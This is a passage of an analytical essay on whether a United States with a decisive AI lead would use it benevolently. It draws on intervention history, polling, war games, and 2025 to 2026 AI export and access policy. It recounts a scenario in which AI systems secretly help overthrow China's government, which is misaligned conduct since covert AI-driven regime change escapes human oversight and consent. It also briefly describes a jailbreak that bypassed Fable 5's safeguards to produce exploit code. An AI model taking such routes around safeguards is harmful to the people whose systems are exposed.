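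Officials often defended such interference by saying that the other superpower was doing it too, but Levin found only seven elections in which both intervened. The 81 cases do not show that the United States respected self-government less than the Soviet Union did, because Moscow did not need to influence elections in countries such as Poland, where the communists did not allow competitive ones. Some American interventions also helped democracy, including support for the campaign that defeated General Pinochet in Chile's 1988 plebiscite. The practice continued after the Cold War. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the count to 2014 and added 37 per cent more cases, some of them from the earlier period.

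Overthrowing a dictator could increase self-government if a democracy followed. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases of one state imposing regime change on another. Even sponsoring elections did not produce democracy unless the country was already fairly rich, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government. That fits the American successes in Germany and Japan and the failure in Haiti, which the United States occupied for 19 years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes writes that more than 40 per cent of countries with an imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. Many of these countries were unstable beforehand, so the intervention may not have caused every war.

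Peceny (2014) thinks Monten and Downes may miss some successes because their definition includes only cases in which a foreign government forced a leader out. This excludes El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed a government it supported to become more democratic, and the settlement that ended the war in Bosnia. He also points out that a simple comparison shows more democracy where the intervener tried to build democratic institutions. The effect becomes uncertain when Monten and Downes compare these countries only with similar ones, which he accepts is the better test.

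Great powers mostly intervene in foreign civil wars to rescue allies and clients, according to *Great power interventions still predictable in an unpredictable world* (Cambridge University Press, 2025). A government that has bought major weapons from a great power in the previous five years is about 60 per cent more likely to get that power's military support, while governments that systematically abuse human rights are no more likely than others to face intervention. The study gives little support to advocates of American leadership who might hope that even failed interventions had democratic aims.

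### Guarantees, markets and medicine

None of these datasets counts the countries that the United States protected, or those it could have attacked but did not. The United States has annexed almost no territory since 1949. The main exception, the Northern Mariana Islands, voted by nearly four to one in 1975 to become an American commonwealth. The United States returned Okinawa to Japan in 1972 and handed the Panama Canal to Panama in 1999, and in 1991 it led the coalition that reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. Its record on annexation has been less consistent lately. In 2019 it recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened European countries with tariffs for opposing his demand for Greenland, then withdrew the threat.

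American security guarantees cover dozens of countries, most of which asked for them. American forces left France after its government told them to in 1966, and they left the Philippines in 1992 after the Philippine senate rejected a new treaty on bases. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia for showing similar independence. The two American withdrawals are some of the best evidence for American restraint, because neither France nor the Philippines could have expelled the Americans by force without unacceptable losses. But when Iraq's parliament voted in January 2020 to expel foreign troops, Trump threatened sanctions and the Americans stayed.

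The United States also kept its market open to countries that became its competitors, most strikingly by supporting China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. American companies expected to profit, and many officials hoped that trade would make China more liberal. Even so, a hegemon that wanted to keep every other country weak would probably not have helped its most likely rival grow rich. American policy has since changed, and in 2025 Trump raised average tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s.

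PEPFAR, an American programme to treat and prevent HIV, mostly in Africa, is better evidence of sharing than the Marshall Plan because its recipients had much less to offer in return. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives, an estimate that relies on a model of what would have happened without the programme. Eran Bendavid and colleagues (2012) compared adult deaths in nine African countries that PEPFAR focused on with deaths in 18 others. The odds of dying fell by about 16 per cent more in the nine countries, which implies about 740,000 fewer deaths between 2004 and 2008.

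President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, a program to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, in the same January 2003 speech in which he made his case against Iraq. A government can be generous and aggressive in the same year, so evidence that it shares benefits does not show that it uses power with restraint.

PEPFAR paid for life-saving treatment abroad for two decades, with support from both parties and through three changes of president. One president could still interrupt that treatment by signing an order. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump paused foreign aid for a review, and clinics that depended on PEPFAR had to stop work or send staff home. The administration exempted life-saving treatment within days, and Congress later refused to cancel $400 million of the programme's money.

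### Whether American primacy kept the peace

No two great powers have fought a full-scale war against each other since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, although Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. In his review of Monteiro, Wohlforth argues that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, measured by the number of wars, the number of dead or a person's risk of dying in organised violence. He now credits the peace among major powers to Washington's choice to keep protecting important regions as well as to American dominance.

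Stephen Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth developed the point about protection in 2013. They argued that a guarantee to South Korea or Japan discourages attackers and means the two countries need not arm against each other. Withdrawing the guarantees might save money but lead to arms races and more nuclear powers.

Christopher Fettweis replied in 2017 that peace had also spread in regions where the United States did little, and that wars did not become more common when it cut its forces in the 1990s. Nuclear weapons, trade and a growing distaste for conquest could explain much of the decline in war, and the peace among great powers began decades before the United States had no rival.

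The world has become more violent since Wohlforth wrote. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has been Europe's largest war since 1945. American relative power had declined by then. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* puts the American share of world output, adjusted for price differences between countries, at 21.6 per cent in 1980 and 14.6 per cent in 2025. Advocates can reasonably say that peace weakened along with American primacy, though critics can answer that the invasion of Iraq and the intervention in Libya helped cause some of the disorder.

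Nobody can observe how these decades would have gone without a dominant United States. Wohlforth makes this point against Monteiro, whose theory implies that weak states would be safer if they could find another great power to protect them. During the Cold War, such protectors often made regional wars longer and deadlier. But Wohlforth's own claim that American engagement kept the peace also depends on a comparison that cannot be observed, with a world in which the United States withdrew.

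### Wright's comparison with China

In February 2026, Robert Wright wrote in Nonzero that China had not launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and he listed American actions over the same period that he considers violations of the UN Charter. The Charter bans force between states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The table gives the United States' justification for each action and the main objection to it.

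| Action | American justification | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Grenada, 1983 | Request from neighbouring states and the governor-general; safety of American students | UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9 |
| Panama, 1989 | Safety of Americans; defence of the canal; consent of the winner of an annulled election | General Assembly deplored the invasion by 75 votes to 20 |
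| Serbia, 1999 | Preventing atrocities in Kosovo | No Security Council authorisation |
| Iraq, 2003 | Iraq's breach of earlier Council resolutions | Most Council members did not think these authorised war |
| Air strike in Iraq, 2020 | Self-defence against Iran and its allies | No public proof of an imminent attack; no Iraqi consent |
| Iran, June 2025 | Collective self-defence with Israel | Israel had struck first, and Iran had no nuclear weapon |
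| Venezuela, January 2026 | Arrest of Nicolás Maduro, an indicted man it did not recognise as president | An indictment gives no right to use force in another country |

The American entries describe real events, and most international lawyers would probably agree with Wright about most of them. The claim of consent is strongest for Grenada and Panama, and the moral case is strongest for Kosovo. Wright even leaves out some actions, such as the missile strikes on Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018.

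Wright's claim about China is too generous. Chinese troops seized border heights from Vietnam in heavy fighting in 1984, and in 1988 the Chinese navy killed 64 Vietnamese while taking a reef in the South China Sea. An accurate version would be that China has not mounted a full-scale invasion since 1979. Wright also blames American economic pressure for ultimately leading to the deaths of thousands of Iranian protesters. Sanctions may have helped cause the protests, but the Iranian government killed the protesters.

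Counting illegal acts does not measure the harm they caused, which varied widely. Panama has held competitive elections since the US invasion of 1989, whereas the Iraq war led to hundreds of thousands of deaths and rested on a false belief that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

Venezuela is harder to judge. Maduro was a dictator who had almost certainly lost the 2024 election, so removing him could have given Venezuelans more say over their government. But Trump said the United States would "run" the country for a time, and when Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, the United States dealt with her instead of installing the opposition. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Downes and Monten, advises interveners to focus on changing institutions, not leaders.

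Wright expected another attack on Iran, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war. Trump said its purpose was to eliminate imminent threats. The Ideas Letter reports that only 41 per cent of Americans supported the war when it began, far fewer than have usually supported American wars in their first days. Low public support did not prevent the war, which gives less reason to hope that voters would restrain a president with a decisive AI advantage, who could fight with fewer American casualties.

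The recent actions may not be typical of a confident hegemon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called unipolarity "an anomaly", but Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026), in *The Unipolar Delusion*, argue that Washington still acts as if nobody could challenge it. A government worried about decline might use force more readily than one sure of its position. Wright thinks American lawlessness long predates Trump, although Trump may be increasing its pace.

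Advocates reasonably reply to the comparison with China that China has never held comparable power. It opened its first overseas military base only in 2017, and it could not have fought in most of the places where the United States has. Where it is much stronger than its neighbours, as in the South China Sea, it has built bases on disputed reefs and rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling in favour of the Philippines. Its record since 1979 therefore cannot show how it would use global dominance.

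The reply supports the comparative version of the premise, that the United States would use dominance better than China, but somewhat weakens the absolute version, that it would use dominance well. If Chinese restraint reflects a lack of power, American restraint may too, and the United States did intervene more often after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its conduct with the world's best conventional forces is also uncertain evidence of how it would act with superintelligence.

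### Adversaries that could strike back

Even at the height of unipolarity, some countries could deter the United States, a limit on American power that a decisive AI advantage is supposed to remove. Monteiro separates these countries, which include all the nuclear powers, from those that could not. Every government the United States has gone to war with since 1991 belonged to the second group. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and the United States and its allies bombed it in 2011. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no American president has attacked it. When Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden sent weapons but ruled out sending troops because he feared a third world war.

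The contrast is not clear-cut, because five of the eight other nuclear powers that Monteiro lists are American allies or partners, and North Korea could devastate Seoul with conventional artillery. But a decisive AI advantage would leave every country unable to deter the United States. Monteiro's division therefore suggests that American treatment of countries already in that position is a better guide to how the United States would behave than its caution towards Moscow or Beijing.

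Most countries in that group have never fought the United States. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and Canada could not withstand an American invasion for long, yet the United States has invaded neither since 1949. Weakness alone evidently does not bring an attack. The governments it did attack, in Panama City, Belgrade, Baghdad, Tripoli, Caracas and Tehran, had all defied it, and most treated their own people or neighbours brutally. A weak country that stays on good terms with Washington therefore has fair grounds to expect peace, but one that might someday need to refuse an American demand has much weaker grounds.

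## Experiments, war games and polls on restraint and trust

Survey experiments test what people would accept in slightly different circumstances, which can't be done with historical events such as the Cold War. Researchers describe an imaginary crisis to several groups, change one detail for each group and compare the answers. These experiments matter to the benevolent-hegemon premise because a government that no foreign country can punish has to be restrained from inside, and voters will restrain it only if they care how it treats foreigners.

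### Support for nuclear strikes

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested whether Americans regard using nuclear weapons as unthinkable. They told about 750 adults that al-Qaeda was building a bomb in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill about 1,000 civilians. Fewer than a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when the two were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed. Those who opposed the nuclear attack seemed mainly to fear a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. A decisive AI advantage would weaken that objection, because no other country could safely follow the American example.

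In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a harder choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. In their mock news story, Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. As War on the Rocks describes the story, the fighting had already killed more than 10,000 American troops, and an invasion would probably kill another 20,000. The alternative was to bomb an Iranian city in the hope of ending the war. Their *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* restates the finding that 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. In a separate group, 67 per cent preferred a conventional strike that would kill as many, so some respondents evidently objected to the nuclear weapon more than to the deaths.

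Another group read that the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. Fewer than half preferred it to the invasion, but 60 per cent would have approved if the president had ordered it, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). A president who orders a strike can therefore gain the approval of people who would have chosen the invasion. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons in wartime.

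The exact percentages deserve less weight than they usually get, because the sample was small. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives it as 620 people. They were split among at least three versions of the story, which leaves about 200 people for each and a margin of error of about seven points either way. The 56 per cent may therefore not reflect a majority of Americans, though it certainly reflects a large share.

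*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reran the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans and varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued. When the scenario did not mention American deaths, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. That share rose to more than 20 per cent with 100 American lives at stake and to half with 40,000. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent over the same range. Until American losses reached 8,000, respondents hardly distinguished between killing 100,000 Iranians and killing 2 million.

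Support was lower than in 2015, when saving 20,000 American lives was enough to persuade 56 per cent. Opinion may have softened, but the samples also differ. Slovic and colleagues used paid online volunteers. Nearly all were Democrats or Republicans, in about equal numbers, and most had at least some college education.

These results are partly reassuring about a hegemon with superintelligence. It would seldom have to risk its own troops, and when the story mentioned no American deaths, about six in seven respondents rejected the nuclear strike. But that strike would have killed at least 100,000 people. None of these experiments tested support for a cyberattack that shut down a country's data centres and killed almost nobody, which is closer to what advocates of a decisive advantage have in mind. The study's results also hint that weapons that could spare the US any losses in a war would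 be unusually popular. Respondents were more willing to bomb when bombing would cut American deaths from 8,000 to none than when it would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both strikes would save 8,000 troops.

The public is also divided by party, which matters for how durable its restraint is. Among Republicans, 43.5 per cent supported the strike that would kill 100,000, compared with 20.6 per cent of Democrats. Most of the gap reflected punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, which were much more common among Republicans. A president who depends mainly on one party's voters may therefore face much weaker or stronger restraint than the national average suggests.

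Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In a real crisis, people would hear members of Congress and retired generals argue against the president, and might see pictures of the dead. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls this research's evidence impressive but its theory faulty. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the 2015 experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and argued in 2020 that the norm against killing civilians is stronger than Sagan and Valentino allowed. Sagan and Valentino think surveys understate public support for attacks that kill civilians, because a survey cannot recreate the urgency and anger of a real war.

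Low initial support for the 2026 war with Iran is rough evidence that Americans may be slower to back a war of choice than to approve harsh methods in a war that someone else started.

Foreign opinion may not restrain Washington much. NSC 68 predicted in 1950 that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war and that western Europeans would be more inclined to think it unjust. Schwartz (2024) tested a similar idea in the United States and India by varying which country used nuclear weapons. He reports in Lawfare that people supported an attack by an ally or partner as much as one by their own government, with support between 37 and 54 per cent. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, and under a decisive AI advantage no country could retaliate either.

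### Striking democracies and non-democracies

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked people about a foreign country that was about to develop nuclear weapons, a scenario closer to the one a dominant United States would face. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Describing it as a democracy reduced support for a military strike by about 11 percentage points in the United States and 13 in Britain. Respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought attacking one was less moral.

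American voters would probably object more to bombing a superintelligence programme in India than one in China. This fits democratic peace theory, although a substantial minority of Americans were willing to strike even a democracy.

*Separate but Unequal* (Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, 2025) proposed that Americans are reluctant to attack democracies because the word "democracy" makes them picture a mostly white country. *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks, 2025) reanalysed the evidence and disagreed. When an earlier survey asked people to describe the imaginary country in their own words, nobody mentioned skin colour. In the experiments from *Separate but Unequal*, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country, and they remained reluctant to attack democracies even when the story stated the population's race. On this evidence,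 Tomz and Weeks's reply is convincing, at least for how Americans answer surveys.

The same reluctance may exist in China. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large experiment in which Chinese respondents were as unwilling to use force against democracies as people in the West. *How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace?* found that Chinese respondents were no more reluctant to attack democracies than non-democracies once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the attack, though Brazilian respondents were. If the first result is right, Americans' attitudes would be no gentler than those of the Chinese, so the case for preferring an American hegemon has to rest on American voters' power to punish their leaders.

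In both Brazil and China, UN approval affected support for using force more than the target's form of government did. If Americans respond the same way, a lack of UN approval might usefully restrain the United States. But an unrivalled United States could put heavy pressure on Security Council members, and American voters would then learn little from the Council's approval.

### How players use a lead in AI

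War games put people in the position of governments, so they can show strategies that a survey would miss. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among AI projects, some of them secret. Teams commit to these choices before they learn what the others have done. Their goal is "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice.

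Most games had no single winner. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and one side only occasionally gained such a large cyber advantage that the game ended early. More often, players with stronger cyber forces used them to steal research from whoever was ahead.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet's research, and American teams also attacked when they were losing. Some of these conflicts became military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Fearon's theory predicts such attacks when a rival is about to become much stronger, though many of the players had probably read similar arguments.

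Teams with a lead showed little restraint in using it. In almost every game, facilitators asked the deploying team whether it wanted to delay because of imminent safety concerns, and no team ever did. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When the facilitator asked each party to these agreements in secret whether it was complying, usually at least one was cheating, and it had substantial AI research resources of its own.

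When a simulated election in the games replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, other players could no longer rely on existing agreements with the United States. This seems relevant to whether American restraint would last, but the evidence is weak. Dice decided the elections, and half of the games took place in Britain, where the players had to guess how a Republican president would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

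Over the four years, the facilitators came to see an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement kept Western states autonomous. A Chinese official could reasonably ask for the same assurance of China's autonomy before accepting an American victory.

The 43 games are much weaker evidence than 43 separate experiments would be. The three facilitators had designed the game, judged the players' moves and reported the lessons, and they had written records for only 17 games. Games usually had eight to 12 players, many of whom worked in AI or were training to work on its governance. The rules reward teams for accumulating military and cyber power, so it is unsurprising that they do. The rules also set how much power advanced AI brings, though the national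 security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed had reached no consensus on this.

Intelligence Rising ends at about the moment when someone wins, which is its most serious limit as a test of the premise. It can show how people race and how losers react, but hardly anything about how a winner would govern. Other exercises have similar gaps. In one that RAND published in 2025, players acting as senior American officials had to respond to a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents, which tested how they handled a crisis, not how they would use supremacy.

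*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, followed about 25 tabletop exercises. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the United States keeps control of its AI and makes a deal with China. American and Chinese AI systems then secretly help to overthrow the Communist Party in a bloodless coup, which leads to elections. Other countries join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control. The group wrote this ending itself and does not recommend the choices that lead to it, but the ending illustrates how an American victory could bring peace and prosperity without letting other societies choose their own governments.

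### What people abroad and at home believe

No major poll asks whether the United States would use superintelligence kindly. The closest is a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, which asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country to do it and 47 per cent did not.

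People who say they trust a government to regulate AI may mean only that its officials are competent. Still, more people trusted the United States than China, which fits the comparative version of the premise, but in the median country most people did not say they trusted either. More people trusted the European Union than either, perhaps partly because it is known for regulating technology and has no army it could use to dominate others.

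Trust in the United States has also suffered among its allies. In another Pew survey from 2025, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, though 55 per cent also named it as their most important ally. In a European Council on Foreign Relations poll that November, only about one in six EU citizens considered the United States an ally, while about one in five called it a rival or an enemy. All these surveys came before President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland in January 2026.

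Americans do not seem eager for an AI race. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American technological leadership, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to superintelligence, also reported in 2025 that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The project and the institute have opposite leanings, which makes their agreement on speed more persuasive.

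Opinion on government control is less settled. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 58 per cent of Americans feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, but 62 per cent had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. Many evidently want public control but have little trust in the people who would exercise it. None of these questions concerned foreigners. Americans who want to go slowly for their own safety could still support a president who used a safe superintelligence to coerce other countries.

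### Why distrust matters even if the premise is true

A rival cannot know in advance whether the United States would be a benevolent hegemon, so it has to act on what it believes. Suppose it gives American benevolence a probability of t, and values living under a benevolent United States at 60, living under an abusive one at 10, and trying to stop the American programme, with all the risks of war, at 35. Accepting American supremacy is then worth 60t + 10(1 − t) to the rival, which is more than 35 only if t is above 50 per cent. If t is lower, the rival resists, even if the United States would in fact have been benevolent.

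The same sum can be used to compare two things that might reassure a rival. If Washington offered to share enough to raise the value of life under a benevolent hegemon to 85, the rival would accept at any t above 33 per cent. If the rival instead kept some protection that raised its worst case from 10 to 25, the threshold would fall to 29 per cent. In this example, a modest guarantee against abuse lowers the threshold more than a much larger promise of benefits, but a decisive advantage would leave no such guarantee.

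Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might prefer a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories to permanent insecurity, and might hope the war would stay limited. They see three ways a racing country could avoid this danger: its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, it might keep its project secret, or its rivals might believe they could win the race themselves. China is unlikely to overlook the implications of superintelligence when American executives and officials discuss them in public, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. A rival that believes it can win has less reason to attack, but it will believe this only if the race is close, and advocates want a large lead.

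Distrust does not always lead to resistance. Many Europeans doubt the United States but still rely on it for defence, because the alternatives look worse or would take years to build. Polls also measure public opinion, but governments decide whether to resist, and no survey covers the views of China's leaders. A country too weak to attack is more likely to hedge by buying Chinese as well as American models, paying for its own data centres, or helping to build a rival bloc. Such measures would shrink the American lead and prolong the contest, even if the fear behind them was mistaken.

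## How the United States has shared and withheld AI, 2025–2026

Since January 2025, two administrations have decided which countries may buy advanced AI chips, who abroad may use the strongest American models, and whether to join international agreements on AI. These decisions are the most direct evidence so far of how the United States treats other countries while it leads in AI, though its lead has been small.

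### A lead of months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both estimates exclude models that American companies have built but not released, so the full lead is probably longer, though it still looks much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner hoped for.

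While the American lead is short, Washington has a reason to share AI, because a country that loses access to American models can use Chinese ones, and a reason to withhold it, because Chinese companies are close enough to benefit from whatever they can copy. A decisive advantage would remove the first reason and weaken the second, so American conduct since 2025 is only indirect evidence of how the United States would behave if it had one.

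### From published tiers to private deals

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rule capped each of the remaining countries, roughly 150 in all, at about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. One American company, xAI, already had twice that many in a single building in Memphis. The rule also covered model weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

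The Biden administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and its close allies. But the middle tier included India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland, a NATO ally that relies on American protection.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department said the rule had reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The complaint was fair, but the tiers had at least told every government in advance what it could buy, and the administration replaced them with separate deals.

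The largest early deals were in the Gulf. That same week, Trump visited the United Arab Emirates and announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. The United States asked neither monarchy for political reform, so it respected their forms of government, though not necessarily their people's right to choose them. The deals are weak evidence of sharing because both countries had a great deal of money to offer.

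In July 2025 the AI Action Plan made AI exports a general policy. An executive order issued the same day created a programme to help American companies sell complete packages abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with support from federal lenders. The plan also recommended that, if allies sold China equipment that the United States would not sell, it should press them with tariffs and with export rules that reach foreign companies using American technology.

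Policy towards China itself was more permissive than this suggests. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, in April 2025 and agreed to resume them in July. That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly argued for sharing as a way to create dependence, saying on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

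### Who could use Mythos first

Chips were the main instrument of American policy until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

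The company chose these partners itself. At first they were mainly American companies, banks and government agencies, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model. No EU institution had access to the model or its findings. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day.

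Starting with a small group made sense, since every extra user added to the risk of a leak. But a hospital in Rotterdam needs to repair its software as much as one in Boston does, and a private company was deciding how soon European governments could learn about their own weaknesses. After weeks of pressure from those governments, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, around the end of May. On 2 June, CPO Magazine reports, the company announced that 150 more organisations in some 15 countries would join the programme.

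### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

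The order did not give details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

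Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same things. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. These results come from the company whose product was at stake, but they are specific enough for others to check. If they are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get by downloading a Chinese model.

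Officials did not have these results on 12 June, but they did have a report from a major technology company that someone could bypass the system's safeguards. The system's maker had called an earlier version too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Stopping a safe model for a few weeks does much less harm than letting a dangerous one spread.

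The legal basis was less convincing. Lutnick relied partly on a power to block exports that might end up with military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown says that using this power to impose a licence requirement on every foreigner in the world is unprecedented. The department had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

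### What allies lost and said

US allies lost a tool for defending their computer networks and learned how easily this could happen. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it. Foreign cyber defenders lost access along with everyone else, while Mythos-class models were already finding flaws in the systems those defenders protected.

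Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption. Washington reportedly answered that there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) quotes an American official who told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the ban was meant to protect American technology. Officials had first expressed concern about misuse of the models. Protecting American technology is a different aim, and it would justify excluding Britain even if Britain posed no risk.

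The refusal has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also made no exception for Britain. This time Britain was not a partner in building the technology, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, whereas the nuclear partnership took 12 years to recover.

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He thought the mistake would be to accept such dependence and not diversify. European politicians were harsher, and some called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’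 become reality at G7* (2026) reported that the episode strengthened the EU's campaign for technological independence.

Kimi gave these governments an imperfect alternative. Anthropic could withdraw the American models in an evening because they ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can withdraw a model that a foreign government has already downloaded. For now, a country worried about being cut off may therefore find the Chinese offer safer than the American one. This does not prove that China is more generous, since a company that is behind has a commercial reason to give its models away.

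### How the order ended

Lutnick discussed wider access with other governments at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes a plan to let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use advanced American models. Two days later, at a lunch with the leaders, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada was in favour but that nothing binding resulted.

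After talks with Anthropic, the Commerce Department ended the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. The company had also trained an additional filter that, by its own count, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

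| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
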